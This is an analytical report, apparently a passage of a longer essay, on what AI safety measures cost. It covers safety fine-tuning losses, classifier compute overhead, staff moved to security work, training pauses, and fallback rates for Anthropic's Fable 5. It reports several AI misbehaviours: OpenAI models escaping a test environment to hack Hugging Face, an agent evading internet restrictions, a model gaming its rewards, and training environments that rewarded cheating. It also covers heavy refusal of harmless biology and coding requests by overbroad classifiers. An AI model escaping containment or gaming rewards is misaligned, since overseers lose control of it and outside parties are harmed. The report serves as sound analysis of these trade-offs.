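Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, give a reason to doubt that large losses are inherent. They found that when ordinary fine-tuning makes models less safe, poor training settings, such as the step size or the number of examples in each batch, are often responsible. They did not study losses of ability from safety training, but the same settings control how far any fine-tuning moves the parameters.

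### From small open models to a frontier lab

An AI company would notice if safety training lowered its model's mathematics score by 30 points, and it wouldn't release the model. The large losses above come from recipes that a careful developer would probably have abandoned after the first test. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified. They based it on DeepSeek's description of how it built R1, whose last training stage was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning.

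The size of the loss also depends heavily on details of the experiment. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both fine-tuned s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with nearly the same settings. Huang's group reports that the MATH500 score fell to 48.8, and Xie's group reports that it fell to 74.4. Their GPQA scores are almost identical. Because the two groups' MATH500 scores differ by about 26 points on the same model and dataset, their numbers are a poor guide to what happens inside a company with different models, data and methods.

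The evidence is unclear on whether larger models lose less ability from safety fine-tuning. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen on safety examples, the smallest lost about 24% of its score for following instructions, the middle one 6% and the largest 11%. All three are tiny by frontier-lab standards. Tice and colleagues note that their models are also orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in use, and that they left out several training methods that frontier labs now use.

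Some findings should still apply to large models. They also share parameters between abilities, so safety training can in principle interfere with other work. The damage is likely to be uneven, and repairs will work best for abilities that the developer measures or includes in the training data. InstructGPT is the only case here in which a company reported on its own product, and its losses were modest and mostly repairable. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 1.3 points on MMLU is the best evidence for a very large model, although outside researchers did the safety training.

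Together, these results suggest that safety fine-tuning by a competent lab causes little or no loss in the abilities the lab tracks closely. They provide almost no evidence about its effect on other abilities, which a user with an unusual task would need to know.

### Converting lost performance into computing power

Leike's other measure, extra inference compute, is easier to compare with a cost in money than a four-point drop on an exam. If the aligned model needs $T\%$ more compute to match its score before alignment, the tax is $T\%$.

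One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the service keeps the best one. If a model always needs best-of-2 to match its old performance, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%. But one of the four answers would have been necessary anyway, so the extra compute is

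$$10\% \times (4 - 1) = 30\%.$$

The 30% figure fits his definition and his first example. If he counted all the answers, as he did to get 40%, the tax for always using best-of-2 would be 200% instead of 100%.

The scores from Huang and colleagues show how the conversion works in practice. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B solved 48.8% of the MATH500 problems, down from 91.6%. Suppose that each new attempt at a problem has the same 48.8% chance of success, and that the service can always recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is

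$$1 - (1 - 0.488)^4 \approx 93\%.$$

Three attempts would give only 87%, so the model needs best-of-4 on every problem, which is a tax of 300%.

SafeChain lowered the score to 87.4%. Under the same assumptions, always using best-of-2 would raise it to 98%. A second attempt on a random 38% of the problems would restore it to 91.6%. If the service makes a second attempt only after detecting a wrong answer, it needs one on 5% of the problems. Measured in extra attempts, the tax for the same 4.2-point loss is therefore 5%, 38% or 100%, depending on how the service uses them.

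Both assumptions are optimistic. A model that fails a problem once is more likely than average to fail it again, and if it has lost an ability completely, more attempts will not help. The service may find it easy to check a program by running and testing it, but not to check legal advice or a translation. For many tasks the true tax is higher than these figures, and for some the loss cannot be converted into a number of extra attempts.

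Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be too much for a company in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another model. He was much less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises its cost to only 11% of the model's.

A company that has its model make extra attempts to compensate for interference needs more compute. If it has no spare processors, it has to take that compute from other users, so the interference leads to capacity diversion.

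## Company disclosures: computing power and staff moved to safety work

AI companies seldom reveal how they divide processors and staff between projects, but in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI described several occasions when safety work used compute, engineers or training time that could have gone to other work. These resources are the nearest AI equivalents of the beds and nurses that the NHS moved in 2020. Both companies published figures for the resources needed to run some safeguards. Neither seems to have published a measure of how losing staff or training time affected the other work.

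### What classifiers cost to run

A safety classifier uses some compute on every request it checks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system that looked mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. An improved version, guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

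Extra compute and refusals of harmless requests both later fell sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests. Most of the compute saving comes from running the heavier check only when a lighter one, called a probe, finds something suspicious. The probe uses numbers that the main model has already calculated while answering, so it adds almost no work. If the heavier check adds 40% to the compute for a request and the probe flags 2% of requests, the heavier check adds an average of 0.8% instead of 40%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on every request.

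The old and new figures are not directly comparable, because the 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4 and the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fall in compute is too large for this difference to matter much. The refusal rate is harder to interpret, because most people never ask about anything near the forbidden subjects. If one harmless request in 200 came near those subjects, and all the mistaken refusals were among those requests, 10% of them would be refused.

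### The same overhead on a busy cluster

Take a fixed cluster of processors that is busy 75% of the time, and treat it for the moment as one large server. Classifiers that add 23.7% to the work of every request raise its utilisation to

$$0.75 \times 1.237 \approx 0.93.$$

The average wait rises from 3 request lengths to about 13, using the formula for the one-doctor clinic, $u/(1-u)$. With a 1% overhead, it rises to about 3.1. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

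| Utilisation before | Wait before | With 1% overhead | With 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 95 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 6.1 | grows without limit |

Each request also takes longer to process, so starting from 75% utilization, the wait in seconds becomes more than five times as long with the older classifiers and about 5% longer with the newer ones.

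Real services are much less fragile than this because many servers can share one queue, as with the pools of doctors. With a hundred servers, the average wait at 93% utilisation is only about a twentieth of the time a request takes, or roughly one second for a 20-second request. But a cluster of any size that was already more than 81% busy can't keep up with a 23.7% overhead.

The company can also install 23.7% more processors, which returns utilisation to 75%, so that nobody waits longer than before. The overhead then costs the company money, which it may or may not recover through higher prices.

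Usage limits prevent long queues by reducing the number of requests. Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026. For the first week, it let subscribers on several plans spend up to half of their weekly limit on the model, then charged for further use through credits (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic did not attribute these limits to the overhead of its safeguards. But a company that wanted to hold its cluster at 75% utilization could absorb a 23.7% overhead by accepting 19% fewer requests. Response times would look normal even though customers could make fewer requests.

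### Monitoring inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely by type of work.

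That figure looks close to the 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers, but it applies to research, not to customers' requests. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not say what share of its total compute the monitored work used. If the share were 5%, the overhead would be 1% of OpenAI's total compute, and if it were 50%, the overhead would be 10%.

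Customers could still lose out even if their bills don't change, since the same processors can often do research or answer requests. OpenAI might have bought extra processors for the monitoring, or taken them from other research or from its products, and each choice would affect different people. By November, it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The August estimate may not apply to this wider range of uses.

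### Engineers moved to security at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a transfer more like the redeployment of NHS staff. The company had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and in early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen them. Where necessary, this effort took precedence over other work, including research.

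Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Unlike the NHS's instruction to postpone operations for "at least" three months, the exit criteria defined when the diversion would end. But they presumably described the state of the company's security, so a team could meet them regardless of what had happened to the work it had put aside.

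Anthropic published no figures on that work. It did not report how late the postponed features were, whether engineers took longer to fix ordinary faults, or whether the next models were weaker than they would have been. It also did not give the total number of product engineers, so 150 could be a modest share or most of them. Customers can't complain about a feature they never heard of, so complaints would miss the lost features, just as NHS waiting lists miss patients who never joined them.

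Some of the transfer probably helped ordinary users, for example because engineers who work on reliability prevent outages. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on, for about a month from April. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, some because they rewarded cheating and others because the tasks were broken or badly set up. Repairing a broken programming task should make a model better at programming as well as safer. These repairs may have improved ordinary performance enough to make up for a month without new environments, but Anthropic reported no test of this.

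In the month before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic made a second transfer, moving staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It did not name the teams or say how large the group was. Doubling a group of 20 would hardly affect a large company, while doubling a group of 200 would be a bigger transfer than the one in April. The two efforts overlapped, so some people may have worked on both. The safeguards block some harmless requests, and outsiders can test for this far more easily than they can find out what work the transferred staff left undone.

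### Pauses in training

OpenAI twice halted part of its model development in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many research jobs involving cybersecurity or Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Other research and work on customer products continued (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

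Research jobs had to move to more secure systems before they could restart, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. As in the clinic's priority queue, ordinary research on Astra waited longer so that safety research could resume sooner.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the compute for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, so the delays probably mattered more.

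The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got around the internet restrictions in a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). EconoTimes, summarising OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The wider pause may have been shorter, because Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on or just after Friday 25 September. He also reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

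A pause in training frees processors, unlike an emergency that fills a hospital ward. OpenAI could use them for customers' requests, other research or testing its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models, and a lot of compute, to attack the new barriers. If some of the remaining processors went to customers' requests, service may have improved during the pause.

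The more likely loss to customers is that better models reached them later, which is Leike's time-to-deployment tax. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and said that requiring stronger evidence slows releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that the first pause would affect later releases and that new models would still come out soon, The Next Web reports. Nobody outside the company can work out how many weeks customers lost without the original schedule.

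Anthropic argued in August that it had no need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, but it did stop some training. After the summer's incidents, it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. In February it had also discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy. The three-day figure is unusually exact for a safety delay, but it excludes the time staff spent finding the problem and changing the environments.

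### Commercial emergencies and an old pledge

AI companies also divert capacity for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI as competition from Google grew. The company focused on making ChatGPT more personal and harder to leave, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a newsletter-style summary of technology news. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman postponed work on advertising and on agents for health and shopping, and encouraged staff to change teams temporarily. Earlier that year, when a new image generator proved extremely popular, he had warned users on X to expect delayed releases and sometimes slow service, which was a plainer warning than the safety announcements gave them.

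These cases change what a safety diversion should be compared with. Engineers who move to security might otherwise have spent the same months on a commercial emergency, which would also have delayed the feature they were building. Safety work therefore causes a smaller loss than it would at a company that otherwise left everyone in place.

Safety research can also run short of computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team over four years. The team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Because the promised amount was fixed, its share would shrink as OpenAI added compute. If the total rose tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

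Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

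## Tests of a deployed model: Claude Fable 5's safety fallbacks

Outsiders can't see the work that engineers leave undone when they move to safety projects. A safeguard that blocks requests is easier to study, because anyone with access to the model can send it a thousand questions and count how many it answers. Several testing organisations did this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic also tested the model with its safeguards off, so on a few tests the difference between its scores with and without them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance.

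### The launch in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only for a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. The two models have identical parameters and differ only in that Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic applied this to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, and to distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). A fourth safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI models, at first altered Fable 5's abilities without switching to another model.

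Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). On earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, models of this class did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

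### The safety margin

A classifier has to draw a line between clearly harmless requests and clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic sets the line so that the classifier also flags many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also limits the damage from many tricks for getting past the classifier, because a trick that moves the line only a little lets through requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

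Some simple arithmetic shows why a company might accept so many false positives. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is part of a harmful project, $H$ the expected damage if the model then answers it, and $c$ the cost to a harmless user of getting a weaker answer. If the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help, flagging the request is worthwhile when

$$pH > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{H+c}.$$

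If a weaker answer costs a user $1 and a harmful answer does $1 million of damage on average, the company should flag any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. A good substitute model lowers $c$, which justifies flagging even more. Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but nobody has a good estimate of $H$, the damage one more answer would do, and a company that assumes a high enough figure can justify blocking any request.

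Anthropic also argued that a precise classifier takes many rounds of training and testing, and that waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the company accepted a performance tax on some users to avoid a time-to-deployment tax on all of them.

How much biologists lost therefore depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it would have held the model back, a biologist lost almost nothing on 9 June, because she would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway. If it would have released Fable 5 without the biology safeguard, she lost access to the model's best work in her own subject. Anthropic's argument is convincing for a temporary block, but it weakens the longer the block lasts, because the alternative it assumes is a delay of weeks or months.

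### How often requests fell back

Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. But published rates for Fable 5 range from 2% to 100%, mainly because they cover different subjects and count different things.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions. In a separate post, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 2% on a test of professional work tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives a much higher rate for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding with text commands. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports about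 35% for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and 100% for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task.

| Where | What was counted | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, in Anthropic's early data | sessions | under 5% |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | tasks | about 8% |
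| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test | tasks | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | attempts | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | tasks | about 35% |
| ProgramBench | tasks | 100% |

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's estimate. Few people use the model mainly to answer science exam questions, so ordinary sessions should trigger fewer fallbacks than most of the tests.

A low average fallback rate can hide very bad service for a few people, as with the refusal rates of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and all of those sessions fell back, along with 1% of other sessions, the overall rate would be only about 4%. The launch announcement gave no breakdown by occupation.

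### A steady average and a collapsed science score

Vals AI tests models on law, finance, coding and academic subjects. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high rate of refusals through Anthropic's developer interface, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, so Vals AI had Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Vals AI also published scores that counted each refusal as a failure.

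| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The refusals lowered Fable 5's score on the overall index by about a fifth of a point. They lowered its GPQA Diamond score by nearly 38 points, and it dropped from second place to 94th on that test.

The difference between the two GPQA scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the questions. If GPQA made up even 1% of the index, the index would have fallen by at least 0.38 points, but it fell by only 0.22. The index therefore gives science questions of this kind almost no weight. Its small drop is good news for people whose work resembles the tests in the index, but a chemist can learn almost nothing from it.

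Even an average that includes the affected subject makes the loss look small. If one of ten equally weighted tests falls by 38 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by 3.8. A buyer might attribute that to ordinary differences between versions of a model, but people who work in the affected subject would notice the loss at once.

### What the substitute model recovers

With fallback on, Fable 5 scored about 93% on GPQA Diamond. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's test. The two tests may have used different settings, but they suggest that a user with fallback lost about one point rather than 38. The score without fallback still matters because fallback is off by default, so an outside developer's product would have performed at that level unless the developer turned it on.

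GPQA makes Opus 4.8 look like a better substitute than it would be on harder work. Anthropic considers the test too easy to separate current models, so Opus 4.8 had little room to fall behind. The system card also compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on harder tasks in the life sciences and chemistry. The last column shows roughly what a user would lose if every request fell back to Opus 4.8.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
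|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data on single cells | 59.3 | 58.2 | 1.1 |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1 | 86.2 | 3.9 |
| Data problems that human experts failed to solve | 46.1 | 40.0 | 6.1 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 |
| Working out what a molecule does from its structure | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| Answering research questions from patents | 79.8 | 68.8 | 11.0 |

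The loss may be larger in open-ended research. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 over those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes closer to measuring the effect of the safeguards in use, because Anthropic ran the same 89 tasks five times each with the safeguards on and off. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through about a fifth of its attempts, scored 84.3%. The safeguards seem to have barely lowered scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, where Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

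If the safeguards had no effect on the attempts that Fable 5 finished alone, the whole Terminal-Bench loss fell on the attempts that switched:

$$\frac{88.0 - 84.3}{0.209} \approx 18 \text{ points.}$$

This gap is surprisingly large, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it did the whole test itself, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over half-finished tasks. The stronger model may also have had an unusually big advantage on the tasks that triggered the classifiers. Part of the gap could be chance, which can easily shift the difference by a couple of points with 445 attempts per model.

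### Why the score on switched tasks misleads

In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without interruption. The pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8 for some or all of the work. This 5.2-point difference does not necessarily measure the loss from switching models.

But the classifiers flagged tasks by subject, and many were scientific, so the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest for any model. If Fable 5 would have passed 18% of them on its own, the switch barely lowered the pass rate, but if it would have passed 30%, the switch lowered it by 12 points, more than twice the apparent loss.

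The flagged tasks may have been easier, but the evidence is weak. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the exam when it worked alone, while the pass rate on switched tasks was 17.6%. Fable 5 had done some of the work before the switch, which could also explain the higher score. Opus 4.8's pass rate working alone on each group of tasks would help to separate these explanations, but the article gives only its overall result.

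The published figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. Fable 5's combined pass rate was 22.0%. If a share $s$ of the tasks switched, then

$$22.8\,(1-s) + 17.6\,s = 22.0,$$

which gives $s \approx 15\%$, less than half of the 35% that the evaluators reported. The two percentages may rest on different definitions of a refused task.

### The return in July

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

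Claude Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, reports results on the same tests before and after the change. It counted how often the model succeeded on a single try.

| Tasks | June | July |
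|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Diagnosing software faults from a system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Law, banking and consulting | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fault diagnosis accounted for almost all of the loss. The work resembles investigating a break-in, which may be why the classifier flagged so much of it. Fable 5 still ranked first on the two kinds of software task together, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points to 9.5.

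This is better evidence of cause and effect than the gap on Agents' Last Exam, because the tasks were the same in both months. The legal and financial tasks also serve as a comparison group, since their scores would probably have fallen too if Anthropic had weakened the model itself or given each request much less computing power. Mercor doesn't say how many software tasks switched to Opus 4.8, so something else could have changed between the two runs. But the loss appeared in the kind of work that Anthropic had warned about.

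### The biology update in August

On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. The company had rewritten its rules for which requests to flag, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's testing, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

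The substitute had also improved, because flagged biology requests now went to Opus 5, a newer model. Artificial Analysis (2026) later scored Opus 5 at 63 on an updated version of its general index, one point above Fable 5. Switched requests therefore no longer went to a weaker model in general, but Opus 5 was still weaker at advanced biology, which is why Anthropic allowed it to take them.

The 85% is an average over Anthropic's products, and the gain went mostly to people with everyday questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

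The next version, Fable 5.1, changed little for specialists. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran its biology tests on the model on 1 September, the day it was released. Fable 5.1 refused every long task and answered seven of the 100 tasks in one set. It almost always refused work on how viruses evade immunity or how bacteria resist drugs, which could help an attacker. But it also refused to assess how a patient's genes affect the response to a drug, where the danger is much less clear. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other laboratory animals.

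The refusal rate also depended on which coding tool the model ran in. On one test, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own tool and 49.3% of the time in another company's. Outside the tests of dangerous biology, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. By then it had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. A user without fallback would lose this work.

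Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found the same uneven pattern in computing. When Vals AI counted tasks that used fallback as failures, its overall index fell by about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, which tests keeping online services running, the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%, because Fable 5.1 used fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks. These percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%) and 32 of the other 195 with help from Opus models (16%). The classifiers again chose which tasks went into each group, so this gap also doesn't measure how much the switch lowered the score.

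### The rules for current Fable models

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four areas in which Fable 5 and 5.1 fall back: offensive hacking, a large share of potentially dangerous biology, attempts at distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI models. Anthropic also warns people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent fallbacks.

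Anthropic's apps label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn off switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. Returning to Fable doesn't always help, because the request that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation and may trigger it again. Editing that request often solves this.

A user with a harmless request may also have to pay for a refusal. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge when the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request at that stage. Anthropic says false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges. If Opus answers a blocked request, Anthropic bills that answer separately at the Opus price.

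Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes much the same arrangement for the newest version. Most flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that loosen the safeguards for approved work. Anthropic describes the biology programme as one for organisations, so it helps an established laboratory more than a student or an amateur.

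### Restriction or diversion?

The losses in these tests are restrictions: the model had the ability, and Anthropic chose who could use it. Mythos 5 has the same parameters as Fable 5, and it answered the biology and hacking questions that Fable 5 passed to Opus. The August update also restored many answers by changing only the classifier. The June suspension was a restriction too, but it began with a government order.

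For the same reason, interference can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But if interference from safety training damaged some ability before launch, both models would have the damage, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

There is much less evidence for diversion. Running the classifiers takes some computing power, and Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to build the cybersecurity safeguards. But the tests measured whether answers were correct, not how long customers waited, how many requests they could send or which other projects fell behind.

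Anthropic did run short of capacity. At launch it planned to remove Fable 5 from subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately until it had enough computing power to restore the model to those plans. The company attributed this to high and unpredictable demand, not to the safeguards. The fallbacks may have eased the shortage slightly by sending biology questions to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token as Fable 5 and probably used less computing power.

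## Why lost performance goes unnoticed, and how to measure it

Outsiders could measure Fable 5's losses because they knew which subjects the classifiers covered and the service reported every switch to another model. Smaller or unreported losses are much harder to find, even for the company that causes them. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic took weeks to work out why Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had got worse. None of the changes responsible was a safety measure, so the episode is not evidence that safety work makes models worse.

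### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour, and to do so only once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every request, telling the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. It reversed the first change on 7 April, fixed the second on 10 April and reversed the third on 20 April.

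Anthropic knew about the first loss in advance because its tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting. It told users about the change but misjudged how much they would mind. Its checks did not catch the other two losses. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use all missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had gone idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and some staff were not using the public version of the program.

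The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Users had been complaining since early March, but Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different people at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Some users collected better evidence. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ also quotes a user who said that a programmer sees a bad answer and corrects it, while an automated process may carry the mistake through three more tasks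 before anyone notices.

In a similar case the year before, a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to a notice from Anthropic's status page that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in *Anthropic status* (2025). Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting and that the company's privacy practices slowed its investigation.

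### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic used one of Fable 5's safeguards to deliberately lower the quality of some answers, and did not tell the people who received them. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. According to the original description, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or adding a small set of specially trained parameters.

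Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card it published with the model on 9 June. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also expected little effect on anything except frontier AI development, according to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several AI researchers who objected, including Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He worried about people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, who would lose out as a side effect if the safeguard caught them. On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Under the new arrangement, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 and the user sees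 a notice.

The 0.03% estimate is another average over very unequal users, so it can hide a large effect on a few of them. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the model's performance on about 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share.

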